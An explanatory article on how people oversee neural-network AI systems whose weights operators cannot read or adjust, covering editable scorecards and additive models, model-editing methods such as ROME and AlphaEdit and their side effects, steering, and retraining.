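# Human oversight of AI systems whose operators cannot inspect or adjust how they decide

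## What is an AI system whose operator cannot adjust how it decides?

Banks, hospitals, transport companies and public offices use AI systems to sort applications, read scans, steer cars, answer customers or carry out tasks on a computer. Many of these systems rely on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers called weights. Operators can start such a system, stop it and set rules around its use, but they cannot look inside it, find the number behind a bad decision and correct it, as they could with an older, simpler kind of program. People therefore have to oversee these systems indirectly.

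The developer is the organisation that trained the network and can change its weights. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, such as a hospital or taxi company. An overseer is a person the operator assigns to watch the system and step in. European Union law calls the party that puts a system on the market the "provider" and the party that uses it the "deployer", and it gives "operator" a broader meaning.

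### A scorecard that the lender can adjust

Take a lender that decides on small loans by asking four yes-or-no questions and adding up points.

| Question | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Has the applicant held the same job for two years? | 40 |
| Has the applicant made every payment on time in the past year? | 35 |
| Does the applicant have savings worth a month's income? | 20 |
| Does the applicant own a home? | 15 |

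Anyone with 60 points or more gets the loan. Four questions with two possible answers each make sixteen kinds of applicant, and seven of them pass.

Suppose the lender finds that a long-held job predicts repayment less well than it had assumed, and lowers that weight from 40 to 30. A clerk can work out the whole effect on paper. Applicants without a long-held job keep their old score. Those with one lose ten points, but the only people who drop below the line are those who also have savings, have missed a payment and do not own a home. Their scores fall from 60 to 50. The lender can find their names in its files, and if it dislikes the result, it can restore the weight to 40.

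Each weight on the scorecard also helps explain the decision, so the lender can tell a refused applicant exactly how many points they lost for the missed payment.

### What the weights of a neural network are

A neural network multiplies and adds too, but in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on until the last layer produces the final score.

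A single unit shows the difference from the scorecard. Let J be 1 for an applicant with a long-held job and P be 1 for an applicant who paid on time, and let the unit compute max(0, J + P − 1). The result is 1 for applicants who meet both conditions and 0 for everyone else. The weight on J is 1, but the job changes the result only if the applicant also paid on time. The result's effect on the final score depends on the weights in later layers, which may raise the score along one path and lower it along another, so no single number in the network represents how much a long-held job is worth.

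Nobody chooses a network's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate its output. During training, software repeatedly compares the network's output on examples with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a network for tables like those a lender keeps, lists 28.85 million weights for the version that sorts cases into classes, and every prediction uses all of them. The networks behind chatbots can have billions. Because many decisions depend on the same weights, changing some of them to correct one decision may well alter others.

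### Settings and weights

An operator that cannot change the weights can still change other settings. The most familiar is the decision threshold, the score at which the system outputs "yes". Moving the threshold changes which scores pass but not how applicants are ranked. If the lender goes back to its original points and lowers the pass mark from 60 to 55, two more kinds of applicant get loans: those with only a long-held job and a home, and those with only a clean record and savings. Both have 55 points, so the lender cannot use the threshold to accept one group without the other.

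The operator of a chatbot can usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. These instructions may prevent the model from producing an output that it otherwise could. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, count this as a real control, but one that a user can bypass by accessing the same model with a different prompt. The operator of a software agent sets its permissions, which determine the files, accounts and tools it can use. The operator may also choose which version of a model to run, as long as the developer keeps older versions available.

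Some newer networks for tabular data, such as TabAbax, predict from a batch of cases with known outcomes supplied with each query, so an operator can also change the results by changing those cases. Mislabelled or outdated cases can make the predictions worse without any visible sign.

All these settings control what goes into the network and what happens as a result of its output, but the calculation in between stays as the developer left it.

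### Why the operator cannot change the weights

Discussions of "black box" systems often run together three obstacles that call for different remedies.

An organisation can own all of a network's weights and have every right to change them, yet employ nobody who can read them well enough to tell which ones to change. Publishing the weights does not help with this.

An operator may be unable to adjust a model because another company holds its weights. Many operators use a model through an API, an interface over which they send inputs and receive outputs while the model stays on the developer's machines. The same can happen with a simple model. If a credit bureau sells scores but keeps secret the points its scorecard assigns, the lender cannot adjust the scorecard, though the bureau could do so easily.

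The operator may also lack the money, engineers, computing power or examples of correct answers needed to retrain the system. The examples can be the hardest to get, as in the hospital case below.

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, no longer depends on the developer for access. It still cannot interpret those weights, and it may not have the staff to retrain the model. If it does, it can adjust the model through fine-tuning (a short further round of training), but this can also remove safeguards that the developer built in. Manheim and Homewood add that the developer of an open-weight chatbot will generally have no oversight of it once others use it.

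### The pneumonia models

The standard example of a choice between a readable model and a more accurate one comes from American health care in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted factors much as the scorecard does. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

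Another method in the project produced written rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Using the rule to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because it favoured sending home asthma patients, whose lower death rate was due to intensive care.

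The project team could delete the rule. In the logistic regression, which had picked up the same pattern, it could change the asthma weight by hand from negative to positive, or to zero. The team could not correct the neural networks this directly, though Caruana and colleagues note that the asthma error was still fixable. The team could have retrained the networks without the asthma patients, removed asthma from the inputs, or relabelled those patients in the data. But these remedies work only on known errors, and nobody could see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team rejected the networks because of this risk of unknown errors and used logistic regression instead.

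Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here each factor xⱼ (age, temperature, asthma) has its own curve fⱼ instead of the scorecard's fixed number of points, and a few pairs of factors have a joint term fᵢⱼ that a person can view as a heat map. The model adds one value from each curve and map to a constant β₀. The function g links this total, s, to a predicted risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). About one patient in ten dies, so a patient at average risk has a total near −2.2, and adding one point raises the predicted risk from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent.

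The asthma term again wrongly lowered the predicted risk. An expert could now delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing any other term. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. The curves also revealed two suspect patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, possibly because those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

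None of this reduced accuracy. The additive model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, it matched the best neural networks from the original work. Those networks had been more accurate than the readable methods of their time, but people sometimes draw a broader conclusion from the story.

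Setting the asthma term to zero removes asthma from the predicted risk, although asthma raises the risk considerably without hospital care. Redrawing the curve means choosing a figure that is hard to check against these records, since most of the asthma patients received the intensive treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a more thorough fix, adding the missing related factor to the data and training again, but this works only if somebody has recorded that factor. Caruana and colleagues point out that researchers usually cannot ethically alter or randomise patients' care to get a cleaner dataset, so even the owner of a readable model may have to work with flawed records.

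### What editable models can do in 2025 and 2026

The best-known current version of this additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, used one to find overshooting tops, a cloud feature associated with severe storms, in satellite images. They explain that each curve in an EBM works as a lookup table with a score for each range of input values, which can be edited by overwriting scores. After training, they changed a few scores, without retraining, to bring the model closer to how meteorologists identify these clouds. They write that changing a black-box model requires retraining, which may not have the desired effect.

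They also report that an EBM accepts only single numbers as inputs, so they first had to reduce the images to measures such as cloud texture, and that the finished model was less accurate than more complex ones. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training a full model and then letting experts prune or extend it, which may also reduce accuracy.

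The size of that loss varies with the data. TabArena, which *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes as a continuously maintained benchmark for predictions from tables, rates methods by Elo, the system chess players use, and sets a standard random forest (a large collection of decision trees) at 1,000. TabAbax gives the results for 99 methods on 51 datasets as of October 2026, among them these:

| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
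|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Plain neural network | 1,271 | 19.2% |
| Boosted decision trees (LightGBM) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Leading pre-trained network for tables (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The error margins are too wide to show whether the EBM or the plain neural network performs better. By the usual Elo formula, the EBM should beat the boosted trees on about 30% of datasets and the leading pre-trained network on about 2%. A few years ago, an operator could reasonably have said that an editable model performed almost as well as the alternatives on tabular data. The operator would now have to check that claim against these newer networks, which nobody can edit by hand.

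However, average results hide differences between tasks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but are weaker where many factors act together. This may be why the readable models did worse than the neural network on childhood asthma attacks in coastal Virginia in *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026). Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method consistently led at sorting cases into classes. The paper cites earlier work that argues against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and readability, but its own comparison cannot settle the question because it leaves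 out unreadable models.

A model can also be editable in principle but too complicated to edit with confidence. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmissions had 4,456 terms, far too many for an expert to review. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves in current models are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. His alternative allows only smooth, single-peaked shapes, fifteen of them in the main tests. On a bicycle-rental dataset, its typical error was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for an EBM with pairwise terms and 99.8 for an EBM without them.

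For many systems, the operator cannot choose a model that is open to inspection and adjustment instead. A model that needs its inputs as a short list of meaningful numbers is unsuitable for free conversation or for driving from camera images. Software that explains a network's decisions afterward does not make the network adjustable, because it gives the operator nothing to edit. Its explanations are also approximations and, as Billa and colleagues note, may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

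### Control, oversight and the indirect levers

When nobody can edit a model, people can still watch it and act on it from outside. Manheim and Homewood separate these two powers, starting from work by Cullen and Brennan (2017) on company boards. In that work, control combines observation with the capacity for direct action, while oversight relies on indirect observation, "with or without subsequent intervention". Manheim and Homewood define the two terms by timing and level. Control is operational and acts before or during use, through means such as a programmed limit, a person who must approve an action, or a shutdown procedure. Oversight either takes place after the event, as when someone reviews past decisions or hears an appeal, or belongs to management and policy, as an audit before release does.

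In the loan example, an employee who changes the 40 to a 30 exercises control, while an overseer who reads a week of a neural network's refusals and flags a bad one exercises oversight. The flag helps the applicant only if someone has the power to reverse the refusal. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that oversight meant to prevent harm requires control, as well as a person who understands the system well enough to notice a failure. They complain that laws and standards conflate oversight with control, which makes it easy to present a person at a screen as a safeguard without showing what that person can do.

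Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the line if it counts as a separate system, but is part of the control if the system includes both the inspector and the line.

The means of acting on a system without setting its weights by hand are its indirect levers:

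- Retraining runs the training procedure again, on new data or new feedback, so that the weights change; fine-tuning is the smaller version that starts from the existing weights.
- Model editing calculates a small, targeted change to some of the weights in order to change one fact or behaviour.
- A constraint layer puts instructions, rules, filters, permissions or a backup controller around the model to limit what goes in, what comes out or what the model may do.
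- A stop mechanism, often called a kill switch, halts an action, a session, a service or a whole model.
- Logs record what the system received and what it did, so that people can look for errors afterwards.
- Human review has a person check outputs, ideally with the power to override one, that is, to disregard or reverse it.

Retraining and model editing require access to the weights, either directly or through a service the developer offers. An operator can use the other methods without that access, as far as its contract and the product's design allow.

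## Why can nobody open the network and correct one wrong output?

A developer can open the file that holds a network's weights and overwrite any number in it, but it is hard to find a change that corrects one output without disturbing others that depend on the same weights. Model editing can often replace a single fact in a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. It is less dependable when users phrase their questions freely or when edits accumulate, and it is poorly suited to correcting a judgment, such as a decision to refuse a loan.

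### A correction in a model with two weights

Suppose a model has two inputs and two weights. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so f(x) = w · x. With w = (1, 1), the input (1, 1) gives an output of 2, but the right output is 1.

Many pairs of weights would give that result. The pair closest to the original is (0.5, 0.5). Another option is to leave the first weight alone and lower the second to 0.

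| Input | Original weights (1, 1) | Smallest change (0.5, 0.5) | Second weight only (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest change halves the output for (1, 0), although nobody had reported an error there. The output for (1, −1) stays the same because the two reductions cancel out. A developer who wants to keep the output for (1, 0) unchanged can change only the second weight, but then the other two outputs move by a full point. Choosing the outputs for (1, 1) and (1, 0) determines both weights, and therefore every other output.

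The developer also cannot tell from one known error which other outputs share it, or what the other outputs should be. If the output for (1, 0) was too high for the same reason, halving it may be an improvement.

### How the effect spreads in a larger network

In the two-weight model, correcting the output for one input also changes the output for another by an amount that depends on how much the two inputs overlap. The smallest weight change that lowers the output at x by 1 also lowers the output at z by (x · z)/(x · x). For x = (1, 1), the output falls by one half at (1, 0) and stays the same at (1, −1).

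In a neural network the gradient takes the place of the input. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for each weight, how fast the output at x would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step on x moves the weights along this gradient, and to a first approximation it changes the output at z by

−η · e · (∇f(x) · ∇f(z))

Here η is the size of the step and e is the rate at which the error rises with the output at x. The product in brackets is the overlap of the two gradients. The output at z hardly moves if this overlap is zero, but if it is large, the output at z moves too, whether or not it was right before. In the two-weight model the gradient is the input, and with η = 0.5 and e = 1 the formula gives the figures in the table.

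Inputs can overlap much less in a network with billions of weights than in a model with two, and many pairs barely overlap. But the overlap depends on the weights as well as the inputs, so a person cannot judge it by comparing two loan applications or two questions. A developer can calculate it for a given pair but not for every input that users might send.

Networks also pack their internal information tightly. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers call a pattern that the network responds to, such as a mention of a city, a feature, and many features each correspond to a direction in this space. A flat surface has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share it if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Adding one unit of one feature then lowers the reading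 for each of the others by half a unit, which does little harm if the three seldom occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and networks appear to use them to represent extra features, which researchers call superposition. This is one reason a developer cannot expect to find a weight that serves a single purpose.

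### How model editing changes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), for language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part handles each token separately.

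ROME starts with causal tracing, a search for the layer that recalls the fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The researchers run the model once normally and record its internal states. They run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that it usually gets the answer wrong. They then repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its normal value, and see which restorations bring "Seattle" back.

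Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention parts. The team concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

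The method then treats one grid of weights in such a layer, W, as a lookup table. The list of numbers that enters the grid is the key, k, and the list that comes out, Wk, is the value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key that stands for the Space Needle and a new value that leads to "Paris".

For k, the software feeds in the name after each of 50 short random texts and averages what enters W at the name's last token. For v, the desired value, it searches for a list of numbers that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalises values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. Neither step changes any weights.

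The edit itself is a single calculation, given here as in the ROME paper apart from the arrangement of the terms:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′ is the new grid of weights. The difference v − Wk is what must be added to the old output to get v. C is a table of how strong the entries of a key usually are and in what combinations they occur, calculated from keys in a large sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives less weight to the common directions. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number.

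Multiplying W′ by k shows that the edit produces the intended output, v. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ times k equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other key z, the output changes by v − Wk multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀz / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). The side effect therefore depends on overlap again, this time between keys.

The two-weight model is a special case. With W = (1, 1), k = (1, 1), v = 1 and no adjustment for common inputs, the formula gives (0.5, 0.5), the smallest change in the table. If the sample contains (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, the formula gives (0.8, 0.2) instead. The output for the common input (1, 0) then falls only from 1 to 0.8, but the output for the rare input (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0.2. C reduces the damage to common inputs but increases it for rare ones, which a later test is less likely to include.

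An edit is small in that it follows a single pattern, but it generally changes every weight in W slightly. In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10 million weights, because the key has 6,400 entries and the value has 1,600.

Calculating C used to take much longer than the edit. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that the original version of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, processed about 44 million tokens for each layer. That took 36 hours on one graphics processor for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They obtained similar results with less than 0.3 per cent of the tokens, which cuts the preparation to minutes. Preparation time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to editing a model of this size.

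Locating the fact has proved less reliable. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found surprising differences between where causal tracing places a fact and where editing can change it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for inspecting edits, to look for where GPT-2 XL stores the Eiffel Tower's location. Tracing with three differently worded prompts pointed to three different layers (16, 12 and 20). These were a few chosen examples, but they cast doubt on the idea that a fact is stored in one place in the network.

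### Whether the new answer holds

ROME looked almost perfect on the standard tests of the time. Meng and colleagues used it to change 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and the model gave the new answer in 99.8 per cent of cases.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing under conditions closer to real use. They took questions that open language models had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the models, and asked the questions again under the usual rules for testing question answering. Another language model judged the answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot model with 7 billion weights, the six editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier kinds of test.

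The table gives the success rates for that model on the researchers' new set of questions. MEND trains a second network to predict the right changes to the weights, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store the corrections in added modules.

| Method | One edit, earlier kind of test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
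| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Much of the gap came from two features of the earlier tests. As the model produced each word of its answer, the tests supplied the correct preceding words, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When the edited models had to end their answers themselves, they often continued with repetitions or false statements. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. In a separate test on Llama-3-8b, letting the model end its own answers lowered ROME's score from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent, with everything else unchanged.

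The methods also varied widely around the average of 38.5 per cent. Three of them corrected more than half of the errors, which might be good enough for a developer that checks each edit and discards the failures.

A developer that corrects errors as users report them will make many edits in a row, and the results for successive edits were much worse. After 1,000 edits, the average across the three models in the study was about 10 per cent, and most of that came from FT-M. To see why, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 100 edits to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, and tested all the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially, but later edits undid many of its corrections, and new edits also became less effective.

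Even if an edit makes a model produce the right words, the model may not be able to use the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited facts in two open models, for example changing the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then asked the models to complete a sentence saying that her mother tongue "is not". A model that could use the new fact should not answer "English", but the edited models often did. The study covered nine editing methods and four datasets, with 2,000 edits on each.

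On one of these datasets, after the researchers edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the AlphaEdit method, it gave the new answer to 95.6 per cent of the ordinary prompts and, despite the word "not", to 73.1 per cent of the negated ones. When they used the negated sentence for the edit and the ordinary one for the test, the model still gave the same answer in 83 per cent of cases.

Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to an input to force a wrong output. An editing method searches for the smallest change that produces the desired words, which may be a simple link between the name "Darrieux" and the word "English". They think this problem is built into the whole approach, because nothing in the calculation specifies when the model should not give the new answer.

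Their results vary more than their conclusion implies. On one of the four datasets, the edited Llama model gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts, depending on the method, compared with 65 to 78 per cent of ordinary ones. Language models also tend to complete negated sentences badly, so some of the failures may have little to do with editing.

A second test avoids this difficulty by asking the edited model whether the new statement is true or false. On the dataset with the Darrieux example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had given the new answer directly in 65 to 94 per cent of cases, but it classified only 27 to 37 per cent of the statements correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Scores also fell for most other combinations of method and dataset, though one rose from 38 to 74 per cent.

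Benz and colleagues give an example of what may be happening inside the model. Before an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and words linked to that answer did not appear among the model's ten leading candidates until layer 39. After ROME changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one. One example cannot establish the cause, but this one is consistent with the edit forcing the word into the output.

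### What else an edit changes

In tests by Yang and colleagues, single edits did little damage to unrelated facts. A model edited to state whom the photographer Grete Stern married would usually still give the same answer to a question about a London clock tower. After 1,000 edits, the models kept on average only about a fifth of their performance on unrelated questions.

An edit is more likely to disturb facts close to the edited one. If a footballer changes clubs, the model should also update the league he plays in but not his nationality. Researchers call the effects on these related facts ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured them on GPT-J with five editing methods. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so, but so did 64.7 per cent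 of the facts that should have stayed the same.

The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues asked about unrelated subjects while Huang and colleagues looked at facts related to the edited one. The related facts matter more to anyone correcting an error about a person or a product, since users who ask about the corrected fact are likely to ask about them too.

Editing one fact can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an edit to a political fact that alters an answer about music. They also tested whether they could predict such effects before an edit. For each of three models, they took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. They compared these changes with the overlap of the two facts' gradients, the quantity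 in the formula for a training step.

Gradient overlap predicted the actual effects moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.69, where 1 means both put the pairs in the same order. The overlap of the model's internal states in a middle layer predicted them better, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. This may be because editing methods such as ROME calculate their changes from internal states, while the gradient formula describes an ordinary training step. The correlations could be lower for randomly picked pairs, because the researchers chose pairs with a wide range of effects. A developer could still use the measure to decide which facts to protect or to test again after an edit.

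A single edit occasionally ruins the whole model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Two other edits, one placing Sri Lanka south of Australia and one making Paris the capital of Germany, caused no such rise.

The collapse fits a pattern found in earlier studies, in which the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. ROME divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, and in the failed edit both this number and the size of the change to the weights were about a thousand times outside their usual range. A developer can therefore check both before using an edited model. Yang and colleagues used a revised version of the ROME software that calculates its keys consistently.

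### Editors that protect other knowledge

Newer editors try to prevent side effects by limiting the directions in which the weights can move. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects a sample of keys, K₀, for knowledge that the model should keep. It then allows only changes Δ that leave the output for those keys the same, which means that ΔK₀ = 0. These changes lie in the null space of the protected keys. In the two-weight model, protecting (1, 0) leaves only changes to the second weight. A large network has thousands of dimensions, so there is usually room left for the edit.

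The guarantee holds exactly only if the null space is calculated exactly. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which deals with merging edits from several parties, AlphaEdit estimates the space from a limited sample of keys, so a little of each change leaks into other knowledge. *BetaEdit* (2026) attributes the collapse of such methods over long series of edits to this leakage. It adds a penalty for leakage and takes earlier edits into account when making new ones. On several language models, this method preserved both the edits and the models' general abilities through up to 10,000 successive edits. *LOKI* (2026) proposes calculating the null space from the model's own weights instead of a sample, and choosing which layers to change separately for each edit.

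BetaEdit is the best answer so far to the finding that edited models fail after 1,000 corrections. But its results come from standard benchmarks, which Yang and colleagues found can greatly overstate how well edits hold when a model answers freely.

Protecting a sample of other facts does not necessarily protect those closest to the edited fact. In tests by Huang and colleagues, AlphaEdit changed 71.2 per cent of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, the highest rate of the five methods. It was somewhat better than average at updating the facts that should have changed. AlphaEdit was also among the methods Liu and colleagues tested with negated sentences, so limiting the side effects had not made the new fact any sounder.

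Huang and colleagues propose planning the changes to an edited fact and related facts together. Their software does not make an edit if the planned change is unlikely to produce the intended answers. On a benchmark for ripple effects, their method improved scores for both updating and preserving facts by at least 7 per cent. Skipping an edit leaves the original error in place, but a developer may prefer that to a correction that damages other answers.

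The experiments with ROME, realistic questions, negations and ripple effects all used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Leading commercial chatbots run on much larger models whose developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests on them. Edits would not necessarily work better in a larger model, even though it may have more room for them.

### Turning internal features up or down

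Steering changes the network's internal state while it is running, without changing the weights. In a simple version, the tool by Benz and colleagues lets a user pick one of the ten most influential components in a layer's feed-forward part and either switch it off or raise it to the highest level in that layer. The user can undo either change at any moment by releasing the switch, unlike an edit to the weights.

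A single component often takes part in several features because of superposition. Researchers therefore train separate software to isolate the features, and then strengthen or weaken one of them. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly gave the public access to a version of its Claude chatbot in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot mentioned the bridge in conversations about all kinds of subjects.

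The demonstration showed that steering can change a large commercial model, but steering is an imprecise way to correct one answer because the change applies to every conversation in which it is switched on. To correct a single output, an operator would need a separate rule for when to use it.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations mean, could help developers find the cause of an error. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced this representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

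This comes much closer to opening the network and seeing why it gave an answer than asking the chatbot does, since the chatbot's explanation may not match the calculation. But the method gave the researchers a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their change to the answer also applied to only one run of the model, so it would not correct an error for every future user. For now, such work is more useful for investigating a mistake than for fixing it.

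### Why a judgment is harder to change than a fact

A fact such as the location of the Space Needle suits an editing method because it has a subject with a fixed name, from which the software can form a key, and a short answer that is either right or wrong. A judgment about whether an act is honest or an applicant is creditworthy has neither. It may apply to cases that share no words, and people may disagree about which cases it covers.

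In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL with 1,200 moral judgments. One edit changed the verdict on cheating in an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They chose unusual verdicts to see whether an editing method could override the model's usual ones. Then they reworded either the action ("bending the rules during an exam") or the phrase that links it to the verdict.

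| Method | Original wording | Reworded link | Reworded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 79% | 27% |
| LoRA | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63% | 18% | 16% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Ripa and Davies suggest that it did better because moral judgments are spread more widely across the network than facts are, but their results do not prove this. ROME formed its key from the words for the action, so an edit about "cheating" had little to match when those words were missing. This reliance on wording is a weakness of the method, but it also reflects a difficulty with judgments, since the same kind of act can be described in countless ways.

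The study offers little evidence on side effects. The researchers' first measure gave every method the same score, and they describe the tests they used instead as limited. GPT-2 XL is also old and small by current standards.

A refused loan differs even more from the Space Needle example, because the network receives income, employment, payment history and perhaps dozens of other figures, and none of them works as the name of a subject. A developer could calculate a change that turns this one refusal into an approval, just as in the two-weight model. But that correction wouldn't determine whether the same applicant should also pass with slightly lower savings, or whether to approve others with similar records, so the developer would have to decide those cases too.

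The pneumonia networks described above had the same problem. Their error about asthma could affect the predicted risk of every asthma patient, in ways that also depended on age, temperature and dozens of other facts. Correcting the prediction for one of these patients would not have corrected it for the next. To do that, a developer needs many examples of the right judgment and usually retrains the network on them.

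## What does retraining repair, and what else does it change?

Retraining can correct a whole class of errors at once, but it also changes answers that nobody had complained about. A developer therefore has to test the new version on far more than the reported error, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

### From a reported error to a new version

Suppose a lender's neural network keeps refusing loans to people who have just returned from parental leave, because it treats the gap in their earnings like unemployment, and one of them complains. A correction usually takes seven steps, and the lender can carry out only some of them itself. The times below are rough and depend on the size of the model and what is at stake.

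| Step | Who can do it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the error | The operator, if it kept the exact input and knows which version ran | Minutes to days |
| Collect examples of the right answer | The operator and the developer, often with outside experts | Days to more than a year |
| Retrain or fine-tune | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer of the developer's fine-tuning service | Minutes to months |
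| Test for regressions | The developer, and the operator on its own cases | Hours to weeks |
| Release in stages | Whoever runs the servers or sends out the updates | Days to weeks |
| Watch the results | The operator, and the developer if it receives the data | Weeks or longer |
| Roll back if needed | Whoever controls which version runs | Minutes to days, if the old version still exists |

The lender can reproduce the error by feeding the same application into the same version of the network. This is harder with a chatbot, which usually picks its words partly at random. The developer may have to ask the same question a hundred times to learn that the chatbot gives the wrong answer eight times.

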